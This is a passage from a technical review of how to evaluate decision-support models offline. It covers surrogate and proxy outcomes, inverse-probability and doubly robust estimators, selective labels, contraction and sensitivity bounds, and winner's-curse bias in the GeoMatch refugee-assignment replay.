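*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives some evidence on choosing whom to treat, which is closer to what a decision-support model does. The late outcome was revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the effect estimated from the index was indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. Rules that targeted people to maximise raw revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice.

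A change's early and late effects are occasionally opposite. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from online platforms and universities knew about the problem. Most of them thought such reversals were rare, but the documented ones involve the sort of change that looks good on a short-term measure. Facebook switched off some of its checks on content quality, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube did the opposite and demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the comparison group.

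The experts also agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments, and that an index learned from one kind of change can mislead about another. Indices also go out of date. One participant described a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day-7 activity without producing whatever used to make it a good predictor.

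An analyst who has some matured outcomes can use them to correct the index. One method that Chen tests does so as follows:

corrected effect = actual effect in matured cases + λ × (predicted effect in all cases − predicted effect in matured cases)

The weight λ depends on how good the predictions are. Suppose λ is 1 and, in the placement scheme's matured cases, the index predicted a gain of 2.0 points but the actual gain was 0.8. If the index predicts an average gain of 2.2 points across all cases, the corrected estimate is 0.8 + (2.2 − 2.0) = 1.0 point. The correction needs plenty of matured cases, and those cases must resemble the rest.

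Chen compared the methods on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The uncorrected index was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A check for disagreement between the index and the corrected estimate, meant to catch such failures, flagged a problem in just 11% of random splits of the data. Chen therefore recommends the corrected estimate as the main analysis and does not treat passing the check as proof that the index is safe.

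### Systems that learn from a fast reward

Some decision-support models keep learning after launch. A contextual bandit, for example, picks one of several options for each person, observes a reward and adjusts its later choices. If the outcome that matters takes months, developers usually train the model on a faster substitute, called a proxy reward. An unsuitable proxy can then lead to worse decisions as well as mislead analysts, because training shifts the model's choices towards whatever raises the proxy.

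Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), at the online marketplace Thumbtack, propose checks for such systems in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*. The most important are alignment (whether pursuing the reward improves the late outcome) and learnability (whether the program can find the best policy for that reward in a reasonable time).

The obvious way to check alignment is to see whether people with a high reward tend to have a good late outcome. That isn't enough. Suppose the employment service offers two courses and assigns 100 people to each by lottery:

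| | Job-search course | Technical course |
|---|---|---|
| In work at 3 months | 50 | 40 |
| Of those, in work at 12 months | 30 | 36 |
| Not in work at 3 months | 50 | 60 |
| Of those, in work at 12 months | 15 | 24 |
| Total in work at 12 months | 45 | 60 |

Across both courses, 73% of the people with a job at 3 months have one at 12 months, compared with 35% of the others. But a program that learns from the 3-month measure will send people to the job-search course, which has the better 3-month figure but gets 15 fewer people into lasting work. Lee and colleagues require a check that compares options instead of people. The options with a higher average reward should also have a better average late outcome.

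They built artificial data with this flaw, in which the correlation between reward and outcome was +0.77 across individual cases and −1.0 across options. The policy that maximised the reward did 50% worse than choosing at random. They then produced the same flaw in public data on forest types, where the task was to name the type and the reward was a classifier's confidence, by giving rare types extra weight in training, a routine adjustment. As the weight grew, the policy went from 50% better than always choosing the best single option to 83% worse. The correlation across cases was still +0.32 when the policy was already 27% worse.

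To test learnability, Lee and colleagues compared two rewards that favoured the same best policy. One was visible for every case and the other for only 10% of cases. The two tied when scored once on the full set of past data. When the researchers replayed the data step by step, letting the program learn as it went, the always-visible reward led by 50 percentage points in the early stages. An employment service might face this choice between job status at 3 months, which it records for everyone, and employers' feedback, which it gets for a few.

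The remaining checks are whether a simpler rule would do as well, whether the confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should, and how long the results will take. The time needed is roughly the delay before the first rewards arrive, plus the time to enrol people, plus the time for the late outcome to mature, which enrolling more people does not shorten.

The evidence from real use is more limited. In Thumbtack's push notifications, a same-day reward had a correlation of about −0.8 with 30-day conversions across message types, but there were only five types, so the figure is very uncertain. Lee and colleagues later used their checks to choose a reward and launched a system with it. New randomised data from that launch again showed that the one-day reward favoured messages with middling results at best after 25 days. Overall business results did not improve, which they attributed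 to the messages being too similar. They didn't randomise which reward the system used, so nobody knows how much the checks helped. They present passing the checks only as permission to run a live test.

### When the recorded outcome isn't the one that matters

Waiting for outcomes doesn't help if the service has recorded the wrong thing. The framework in *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome that decision-makers care about, Y*, from the proxy outcome Y that the service records and the model predicts. For instance, a doctor cares about a patient's medical need, but the records contain the cost of care.

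Their diagram adds the decision, D, and two kinds of information, X, which the model receives, and Z, which only the person sees. Arrows run from D to both Y* and Y, because a decision can change the outcome that matters (Y*) and the record of it (Y) by different amounts or in opposite directions. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can improve their health but raise their costs, and a model that treats high cost as a bad outcome would count that as a failure. The framework also covers selective labels, where the records contain outcomes only for people who received a certain decision.

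Medical cost is the best-known documented case of an outcome that measures the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted future costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test against recorded costs would have shown no problem. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

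The employment service could make a similar mistake by counting people who leave the unemployment register, which is easier to record than whether they have a job. Suppose it tests two models on 1,000 past cases each and somehow gets both estimates exactly right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Left the register within 12 months | 700 | 600 |
| Left for a job | 420 | 480 |

Model A is 10 percentage points better on the recorded outcome but 6 points worse on employment. This could happen if it often recommends a scheme with weekly appointments, because some people give up their benefits to avoid the appointments. More data of the same kind would only make the service more confident in the wrong model.

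The service can check by measuring Y* directly for a sample of people. It could phone 500 randomly chosen past jobseekers who left the register after the weekly scheme, and another 500 who left after something else, and ask whether they had found work. If most of them answered, this would estimate the share in each group who had found work to within about 4 percentage points. If the shares differed as much as they do here (60% for model A and 80% for model B), the service would know not to compare the models on register exits. Deciding which outcome matters is harder when people disagree about the goal, as they do about what counts as successful integration for refugees.

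## Replaying past cases to estimate a model's value

Once the employment service has chosen an outcome and has enough past cases where that outcome is known, it can replay the new model on them. This estimates the model's policy value, which here is the share of past jobseekers who would have found work if the service had followed every recommendation.

The procedure is short:

1. Take past cases that the developers did not use to train the model, with each record as it stood on the day of the decision.
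2. Run the model on every record and save its recommendation.
3. Compare each recommendation with what the adviser did. Where the two match, the recorded outcome is also the outcome of following the model. Where they differ, the outcome of following the model is counterfactual, so it is missing.
4. Use a statistical estimator to make up for the missing outcomes.
5. Compare the estimate with the average outcome that the service recorded, and work out how much of the difference could be chance.

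Most of the difficulty is in step 4.

### Three estimators

For each past case, let x be the record, a the adviser's decision and y the outcome (1 for a job after 12 months, 0 for none). Let π(x) be the model's recommendation. The analyst may have to estimate two further quantities from the records:

- m(x, a) is the predicted outcome for someone with record x who gets decision a.
- e(x, a) is the probability that advisers make decision a for someone with record x. Statisticians call this the propensity.

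The model-based estimator predicts what would follow from each recommendation and averages the predictions over all the cases:

value = average of m(x, π(x))

"Model" here means the analyst's model of outcomes, which is preferably separate from the decision-support model under test. If the same model both picks people for the course and predicts how well they will do, its mistakes will make its choices look good.

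Inverse probability weighting (IPW) makes no predictions of outcomes. It counts only the cases in which the adviser's decision matches the recommendation, and gives each of them a weight:

value = average of [match ÷ e(x, a)] × y

Here "match" is 1 if a = π(x) and 0 otherwise. If advisers sent one in five people with a given record, each person they sent has a weight of 5 and stands in for four others they didn't send.

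The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented IPW or AIPW, combines the two:

value = average of { m(x, π(x)) + [match ÷ e(x, a)] × [y − m(x, π(x))] }

The formula starts from the predicted outcome for everyone, then uses the matching cases to measure the prediction errors and correct for them. Analysts usually fit m and e on one part of the records, apply the formula to another part, and then swap the parts. An outcome model makes unrealistically small errors on the records it was fitted to, so using the same records for both steps would make the correction too small.

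All three estimators need the same conditions, which Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, set out for a similar problem:

- Unconfoundedness (they call it ignorability). As with surrogate outcomes, past decisions must have been as good as random among people with the same record.
- Consistency. The recorded outcome of someone the advisers sent is the outcome they would have had if the model had sent them. This can fail if following the model would double the number of trainees, because classes would be larger and trainees would compete for the same jobs.
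- Positivity. Every kind of person had some chance of getting each decision. If advisers never sent anyone over 60, e is zero for those people and IPW has no cases to weight up. The model-based estimator will still produce a figure for them, but only by extrapolating from younger people.

The model-based estimator needs accurate predictions of outcomes, and IPW needs accurate propensities. AIPW gives the right answer in large samples if either the predictions or the propensities are accurate, which is why it is called doubly robust.

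### A replay worked by hand

Suppose the service has 1,000 past cases from a year in which a lottery filled the course, and each person had a 0.2 probability of going. The model recommends the course for 400 of them and advises against it for the other 600.

| Recommendation | What happened | People | Found work | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Sent | 80 | 44 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 220 |
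| Send | Not sent | 320 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't send | Not sent | 480 | 192 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 240 |
| Don't send | Sent | 120 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 428 | | 460 |

The IPW estimate of the policy value is 460 ÷ 1,000 = 46.0%. Of the 1,000 people, 428 (42.8%) actually found work, so the estimated gain is 3.2 percentage points. The sample-size calculation for a live trial uses these figures.

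The whole gain comes from the 400 people for whom the model recommends the course. Of those who took it, 55% found work, compared with 45% of those who didn't. Among the other 600, the employment rate was 40% with or without the course.

The formula as written has a standard error of 3.4 points. Part of that error comes from chance variation in how many people matched. The analyst can remove this part by dividing the weighted successes by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cases. The weights here add up to 1,000 (80 × 5 + 480 × 1.25), the same as the number of cases, so the estimate stays at 46.0%, but the standard error falls to about 2.6 points. AIPW also gives 46.0% with a standard error of 2.6 points.

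The standard error of the gain is smaller, about 2.1 points, because the two policies share many of the same outcomes. The 95% confidence interval still runs from −0.9 to 7.3 points, so 1,000 cases aren't enough to rule out that the model is no better than the lottery. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the interval would be 1.9 to 4.5 points. The estimate will tend to be too high if the service picked this version because of its score, an effect called the winner's curse.

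The lottery filled 200 places, but the model recommends 400 people, so part of the 3.2-point gain comes from a bigger course. If the course still has room for only 200, the service might draw them at random from the model's 400. Half of the 400 would then have a 55% success rate and the other half 45%, and the value would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 40% = 44.0%, a gain of only 1.2 points. Replays should compare policies that use the same number of places, or else account for the cost of the extra ones.

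The three estimators agree here because the analyst knows the propensities from the lottery and predicts outcomes correctly for both groups. Suppose instead that the outcome model predicts 60% of the 400 would find work if sent, when the right figure is 55%, or that the analyst believes the probability of being sent was 0.25 when it was 0.2.

| What the analyst gets wrong | Model-based | IPW | AIPW |
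|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Predicted outcome | 48.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Propensity | 46.0% | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| Both | 48.0% | 43.2% | 46.4% |

When only the prediction is wrong, AIPW corrects the error using the 80 people who went. The outcome model expected 48 of them to find work, and 44 did. Each of the four missing successes has a weight of 5, so the correction is −20 successes per 1,000 people, which lowers the estimate from 48.0% to 46.0%. When both inputs are wrong, AIPW removes only most of the error. The analyst divides by 0.25 instead of 0.2, so the correction is a fifth too small and leaves a fifth of the 2-point error. Coston and colleagues prove more generally that the error of a doubly robust method depends on the product of the errors in m and e, whereas the error of the simpler plug-in method depends directly on the error in m. Two moderately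 good models can therefore give a very good estimate.

### When advisers know more than the records show

Now suppose there was no lottery. Advisers sent the same 80 of the 400 and the same 120 of the 600, but they picked the keener people, and keenness isn't recorded. Suppose also that 47% of the 400, not 55%, would have found work if all of them had gone.

The model's policy value is then 0.4 × 47% + 0.6 × 40% = 42.8%, exactly what the advisers achieved, so the gain disappears. At 47%, sending all 400 on the course would have got 188 into work, made up of the 44 who took it and found work and 144 of the 320 who did not take it. But 144 of those 320 found work without the course, so sending them would not have raised the total.

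The records are the same in this story as in the lottery, so the numbers in the table don't change and all three estimators still give 46.0%. AIPW's double robustness doesn't help because it only protects against a badly fitted model of recorded traits, and the trait that matters here is missing from the records.

Sometimes the information exists but the decision-support model can't use it. Coston and colleagues call this runtime confounding. Their example is a child-abuse hotline, where call workers act on what the caller tells them. The county records the calls, but its software can't process speech fast enough to use it in a risk score while the worker is deciding. Other information may be off limits for legal reasons, or because the agency wants a simple model. Developers often drop such fields from their data altogether, which biases the results because past decisions depended on them.

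The analyst should keep those fields for the replay even if the model never sees them. Suppose the advisers' interview notes show that 240 of the 400 people were keen and 160 weren't. Advisers sent 60 of the keen people, of whom 41 found work, and 20 of the others, of whom 3 did. The propensities are 60 ÷ 240 = 0.25 and 20 ÷ 160 = 0.125, so the weighted successes are 41 ÷ 0.25 + 3 ÷ 0.125 = 164 + 24 = 188, or 47% of 400, which is the right answer. This weighting works only if the notes record what the advisers were acting on.

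### Outcomes recorded for only one decision

The employment service learns what happened to everyone, whether or not they went on the course. But a bank only learns whether an applicant repays if it grants the loan, and a court only learns whether a defendant turns up for trial if the judge releases him. This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for the evaluation come from the decision system the developers want to improve.

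A model that looks accurate on released defendants may be wrong about the ones in jail, and IPW can fix this only if every kind of defendant had some chance of release. Often, some kinds had no chance. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The cases that people find easiest to turn down never get an outcome, so a model can only extrapolate to them.

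De-Arteaga and colleagues' remedy is to trust the experts wherever they all agree. They worked with 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, which was known only for cases that the county investigated. They built a model of the call workers' decisions and, where it gave a case less than a 5% chance of investigation, proposed to record the workers' "no" as the true outcome. On the real data this made little difference, probably because few cases were that clear-cut. They then altered the data so that workers were confidently and correctly screening out many cases. A model trained only on investigated cases did badly on these, and testing it on investigated cases alone did not reveal the problem. The remedy assumes that experts are right when they agree, but the researchers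 acknowledge that agreement can also come from a shared bias.

### Contraction

Disagreement between decision-makers is useful because a lenient judge might have released a defendant whom a strict judge jailed, and the court would then have a record of what he did after release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this disagreement in a method called contraction.

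Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 140 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 fail to appear. To test a model:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what each of them did.
2. Rank them by the model's estimate of their risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the number left equals the number the strict judge released. Here that means removing 100.
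4. Count the failures among those who are left. If 45 of the 100 removed had failed to appear, 95 failures remain.
5. Divide by everyone the lenient judge heard and compare with the strict judge. The model's failure rate is 95 ÷ 1,000 = 9.5%, and the strict judge's is 110 ÷ 1,000 = 11.0%.

The model and the strict judge both release 80% of defendants, so the model's better result doesn't come from jailing more people. Starting from the lenient judge's decisions, the model made better choices than the strict judge about which 100 additional people to jail.

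The comparison depends on the court assigning cases at random, or nearly so. If it sends violent offenders to the strict judge, his defendants are riskier, and he may have more failures even if he is better at choosing whom to release. Random assignment makes the two sets of 1,000 comparable, so a difference in failures must come from the choice of whom to release. We still don't know what would have happened to the 100 people the lenient judge jailed, so contraction can't test a model at release rates above 90%. It works best when a very lenient judge has heard many cases.

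Contraction also keeps those 100 in jail even if the model would release some of them, so it tests the lenient judge's decisions to jail combined with the model's additional ones. The lenient judge may have jailed some of the 100 because of something she saw in court. If the model decided alone, it might release 20 of them and jail 20 others instead. In the worst case, all 20 released would fail to appear and the 20 jailed in their place would all have appeared. The model's failures would then rise from 95 to 115, which is worse than the strict judge's 110.

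Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and ask what random assignment can establish in general. They treat the judge's identity as an instrumental variable, meaning it shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. For this to work, judges must differ in how often they release similar defendants, and their assignment to cases must be unrelated to any hidden trait of the defendant.

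Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of all 1,000 defendants would fail to appear if everyone went free. Based on the strict judge's records, the share is between 11% and 31%, depending on whether none or all of the 200 defendants he jailed would have failed to appear. Based on the lenient judge's records, it is between 14% and 24%. Because the two groups are alike, the share must fall within both ranges, so it is between 14% and 24%.

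The formula for an exact figure divides the extra failures by the extra releases: (140 − 110) ÷ (900 − 800) = 30%. This is the failure rate among the marginal defendants, those whose release depended on which judge they got. It applies to everyone only if we also assume that the hidden traits making a defendant's release depend on the judge are unrelated to his risk. Chen, Li and Mao prove that the formula is right if and only if this assumption holds, and they consider it overly strong. The assumption must be false in this example, because 30% is outside the possible range. It is likely to fail in general because judges tend to disagree about the riskier defendants, so the analyst usually has to settle for the range.

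### The New York bail study

The best-known use of these methods is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail in New York City. It used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, of whom judges had released just under three-quarters. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, which is the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The study's main results count failure to appear as crime. The researchers then ranked a separate set of defendants by predicted risk and simulated jailing those with the highest risk.

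If the algorithm had jailed the same share of defendants as the judges did, crime would have been up to 24.7% lower. If it had instead jailed just enough people to match the judges' crime rate, the share in jail would have been up to 41.9% lower.

The simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated their outcomes from released defendants with similar records, so the headline figures are model-based estimates. These would be too favourable to the algorithm if the jailed defendants were more dangerous than their records suggested. As a check, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to run a contraction analysis, which also favoured the algorithm. The extra defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the range of predicted risk, not just from the next riskiest.

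This check depends on lenient judges being about as good as strict ones at using what they see in court. If lenient judges were unusually perceptive, the people they released would be safer than other defendants with the same records, and an algorithm working from their releases would seem better than it was.

The researchers also had to consider judges' goals. A judge who cares mainly about violent crime, or about racial inequality, could look bad at predicting missed court dates while doing well at what matters to her. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and it was possible to reduce racial disparities at the same time. This answers the objection for the goals the researchers could measure.

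A later analysis by the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct, as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported in 2024. That supports the view that there is room for improvement, but it is a more cautious claim than a 24.7% fall in crime. The 24.7% figure also assumes that the algorithm decides every case, and judges who receive risk scores often don't follow them.

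### Putting limits on what nobody recorded

Unlike some courts, many services do not assign cases at random. If each employment adviser specialises in one trade, comparing advisers means comparing different kinds of jobseekers. The analyst can still run a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong the advisers' private knowledge would have to be to overturn the result.

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use the standard marginal sensitivity model. It compares each person's odds of being sent given only the record with their odds given everything the adviser knew. The analyst assumes that the ratio of these odds lies between 1 ÷ Γ and Γ, for some number Γ. Setting Γ = 1 assumes that advisers had no relevant private knowledge, and larger values allow for more. If w is a person's ordinary IPW weight, the true weight must lie between 1 + (w − 1) ÷ Γ and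 1 + (w − 1) × Γ.

Each of the 80 jobseekers who went on the course has w = 5. With Γ = 1.22, their true weights lie between 4.27 and 5.89. In the worst case for the model, the 44 who found work all have the lowest weight and the 36 who did not find work all have the highest. The weighted successes are then 188 and the weighted failures 212, so the success rate is 188 ÷ 400 = 47%, the rate at which the gain disappears.

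A weight of 4.27 means a 23% chance of being sent on the course, and a weight of 5.89 means a 17% chance. So the model's entire gain would disappear if advisers sent 23% of the people who would do well on the course and 17% of those who wouldn't. Advisers who meet their clients could easily be that perceptive. An even smaller Γ would eliminate the gain if they had also used private knowledge about the other 600.

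Whether 1.22 is large depends on the setting. One way to judge is to hide a trait that the service did record, such as months out of work, and see how much the estimated odds of being sent change. If they change by a factor of 1.5, it would be rash to assume that keenness changes them by less than a factor of 1.22.

Private knowledge can favour the model in a replay, and it does when people use it well. Gao and Yin show this with a toy case. A treatment is worth 2 units to half of the patients and nothing to the rest, who would gain 1 unit from going without it. The records don't distinguish the two groups, but doctors usually can, and they choose correctly 80% of the time. The doctors' average benefit is 1.2. A policy of treating everyone is worth only 1.0, but a naive replay puts it at 1.6, because 80% of the patients whom doctors treated were the ones who benefit. An analyst who trusted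 the replay would replace the doctors with a worse rule. Allowing for Γ = 4, the factor by which the doctors' knowledge shifts the odds of treatment here, gives a worst case of 1.0 for the rule, so a cautious analyst would keep the doctors.

An analyst can still calculate bounds on the model's value without assuming anything about hidden knowledge. In the employment example, the model and the advisers made the same decision for 560 of the 1,000 people, and 236 of those found work. For the other 440, the outcome of the model's choice is unknown. The model's value is 23.6% if none of them would have found work under that choice, and 67.6% if all of them would have. Compared with the advisers' 42.8%, the gain is between −19.2 and +24.8 percentage points. These bounds are too wide to decide whether to launch, but they show how much the 3.2-point estimate depends on assumptions.

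With selective labels, bounds can be even wider than necessary because neither policy's value is fully known. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) narrows them by directly bounding the difference between the policies. Suppose a bank wants to replace its loan officers with a model and tests the model on 1,000 past applicants. A decision is right if it approves someone who would repay or rejects someone who wouldn't.

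| Loan officers | Model | Applicants | What the bank knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 500 | 450 repaid |
| Approve | Reject | 100 | 40 repaid, 60 didn't |
| Reject | Approve | 100 | Nothing |
| Reject | Reject | 300 | Nothing |

The bank knows that 490 of the officers' decisions were right, and up to 400 more may have been, so the officers' accuracy is between 49% and 89%. The model's is between 51% and 91%. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the model could be from 38 percentage points worse to 42 percentage points better.

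But the officers and the model both rejected the same 300 people. Both were right or both were wrong about each of them, so these cases don't affect the difference between the two policies. Among the 100 applicants whom only the officers approved, the model was right about 60 and the officers about 40, which puts the model 20 right decisions ahead. Each of the 100 whom only the model approved adds one to that lead if they would have repaid and subtracts one if not. The difference is therefore between −8 and +12 points. This range is a quarter as wide as the earlier one, and narrowing it took no new data or assumptions.

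A modest assumption can narrow the estimate considerably. If the bank is sure that between 50% and 90% of those 100 people would have repaid, the model is between 2 and 10 points better. Guerdan and colleagues show that limiting Γ or assigning cases to decision-makers at random can provide such bounds.

Guerdan and colleagues tried the method on a synthetic version of the data behind Obermeyer's study of medical costs, with about 48,000 records of patients whom an American health system had considered for extra care. Doctors who saw a risk score had made the past enrolment decisions, and the proposed policy was to let the score decide alone. The data didn't identify the doctors, so the researchers couldn't use differences between them and relied on the marginal sensitivity model instead. They compared the policies on negative predictive value, which measures how often a policy is right about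 the patients it turns away. The score alone did worse than the doctors with the score overall and in every subgroup except white patients under 65, for whom the result was unclear. Bounding each policy separately gave unclear results for more of the groups. Because the data were synthetic, the researchers don't treat these results as a verdict on the real programme. In their simulations, the method's narrower intervals were somewhat more likely to miss the true value when samples were small.

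### Signs that a replay has gone wrong

- Few matching cases. The analyst should count them separately for each recommendation. The employment replay has 560 matches, but only 80 of them are people who went on the course, and the whole estimated gain depends on those 80. If there are no matches at all for some kind of person, the replay has no evidence about following the model's advice for them.
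- Extreme weights. If advisers had sent only 8 of the 400 people, each would have a weight of 50, and one more of them finding work would raise the estimate by 5 points. A common summary is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 364 for the original replay and would be 48 with only 8 people sent. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it, so it is worth calculating the result with and without the cap.
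- Weights with an average far from 1. The weights, with zeros for the cases that don't match, should average about 1 over all the cases. With the mistaken propensity of 0.25 they average 0.96, and a larger gap would be good evidence that the propensities are wrong.
- A result that depends on one estimator. If the model-based estimate is 48.0% and IPW gives 43.2%, the model is either 5 points better than past practice or hardly better at all, and the analyst needs to find out which input is wrong before anyone uses either figure. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since all three estimators gave 46.0% when the advisers' private choices had wiped out the gain.

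## A disputed replay: matching refugees to cities

GeoMatch, the decision-support model in the Swiss refugee trial, recommends where in a country to settle newly arrived refugees. The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed it to raise refugees' employment. Case workers make the final placement decision, as *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (2023) explains.

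In 2018, the developers published a replay that projected large gains. In February 2026, other researchers argued that the method behind it could show such gains where none existed. The developers responded with new estimates in May, and in September they published the results of the Swiss randomised trial, so the replay can now be compared with what happened.

### The 2018 replay

In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) used records of 33,782 working-age refugees whom a large American agency settled between 2011 and 2016. Agencies in the United States place refugees who have no ties there mainly where local offices have room. They must report whether each refugee has a job 90 days after arrival.

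The algorithm worked in three stages:

1. Modelling. For each location, the researchers fitted a separate model to the refugees who had gone there. They used these models to predict every new refugee's chance of having a job in every location, based on traits such as age, education and country of origin.
2. Mapping. Agencies place families together, so the researchers combined the family members' chances into the probability that at least one of them would find work. For two adults with chances of 30% and 40%, this is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%.
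3. Matching. A program searched for the assignment of families to locations with the highest average probability. Each location could receive only as many families as it had in reality.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 919 refugees who arrived in the third quarter of 2016 and could have been placed in any city. Under their actual placements, 34% had a job after 90 days. In the replay, the researchers estimated that 48% would have had one under the algorithm's placements, a relative increase of about 41%.

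A second test used Swiss records of 22,159 people who arrived between 1999 and 2013 and received a form of protection short of full refugee status. For 888 people who arrived in 2013, the replay projected that employment at the end of the third calendar year would rise from 15% to 26%. This test leaked information from the future, because the training data included third-year outcomes for people who arrived as late as 2012, which were not yet known in 2013.

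The researchers wrote that the algorithm should ideally go through a randomised trial.

### How choosing inflates an estimate

The 48% and the 26% are model-based estimates that average the model's predictions for places the algorithm chose because those predictions were high. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) had already pointed out that earlier work used the same predictions both to place refugees and to judge the placements, which invites the winner's curse.

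Suppose a refugee has a 40% chance of finding work in either of two cities. The model's prediction for each city is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The algorithm picks the city with the higher prediction.

| Prediction for city A | Prediction for city B | Prediction for the chosen city | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
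| 50% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Average | | 45% | 40% |

The predictions for each city are right on average, but those for the chosen city average 5 points too high. With ten cities, at least one prediction is almost certain to be 50%, so the apparent gain from choosing rises to 10 points, though the true gain is zero. Limits on how many people each city can take restrict the choice, but the algorithm still tends to choose places whose predictions are too high.

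The usual remedy is sample splitting, in which the analyst fits a second model to different refugees and uses it to score the chosen city. If the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's, its predictions for the chosen city average 40% and the false gain disappears.

### A simulated world with nothing to gain

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested the 2018 method on simulated refugees for whom the right answer was known. They copied the published mix of ages, nationalities and other traits, and spread the refugees over 43 locations in realistic proportions. Each refugee's chance of a job was the average of a personal score and a location score.

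If a refugee's chance of employment is the average of a personal score and a location score, no assignment that fills the same places can raise expected employment. Suppose two refugees have personal scores of 60% and 30%, and two cities have location scores of 20% and 50%. If the stronger candidate goes to the weaker city, each refugee has a 40% chance of employment. If they swap, the chances are 55% and 25%. The expected number employed is 0.8 either way.

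Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to place 1,000 new ones, and repeated this 250 times. With the type of model and evaluation from the 2018 paper, the estimated gain was around 60%, enough to raise an employment rate of 34% to about 54%, but the true gain was zero. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains, although their ranking changed when the researchers altered the simulation.

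They also tried a check from research on Annie Moore, a similar tool that another American agency uses. The check scores the placements with many models, each trained on a random resample of the original data. With boosted trees, the type of model in the 2018 paper, the false gain shrank but remained large. IPW was right on average, but its estimates varied so much from run to run that a single estimate was of little use.

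The simulation shows that the 2018 method could have produced an estimated gain of that size whether or not the gain was real. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that GeoMatch fails. The problem extends well beyond refugee matching. They surveyed 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade and found that 53 used model-based evaluation.

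### Why accurate models don't rule it out

Many of those papers gave no justification for the method. The others cited the model's accuracy and calibration, random assignment in the past data, a type of model flexible enough to capture the truth, or sample splitting. Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples showing that even a combination of these isn't enough to justify the method.

In one, the model has the wrong shape. Suppose a drug's benefit rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then falls to 0 at the maximum dose of 1. Past patients received doses at random, and an analyst fits a straight line to unlimited data. For the 99% of patients with doses below 0.99, the line is within 1.5 points of the true benefit. The optimiser picks a dose of 1, where the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 but the true benefit is 0. Sample splitting can't reveal the error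 because a line fitted to other patients would be the same.

A flexible model avoids this problem but needs regularisation, a standard technique that pulls estimates towards simpler values where data are scarce. Suppose good English raises a refugee's chance of a job by the same amount in cities A and B, but nearly all past refugees went to B. It is then hard to tell from the data whether English helps everywhere or only in B. Regularisation makes the model attribute half of the effect to English in general and half to English in B.

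| | City A, true | City A, predicted | City B, true and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good English | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Poor English | 30% | 35% | 30% |

The model is accurate for almost everyone in the records, because almost everyone is in B. But if a refugee with good English in A swaps places with one who has poor English in B, the sum of their predicted chances rises from 75 to 85 points, while the true sum stays at 80. Random past placement doesn't help, because the records still contain very few people in A. Sample splitting doesn't help either, because it removes errors that differ between samples, and a second model fitted to different refugees would make the same compromise.

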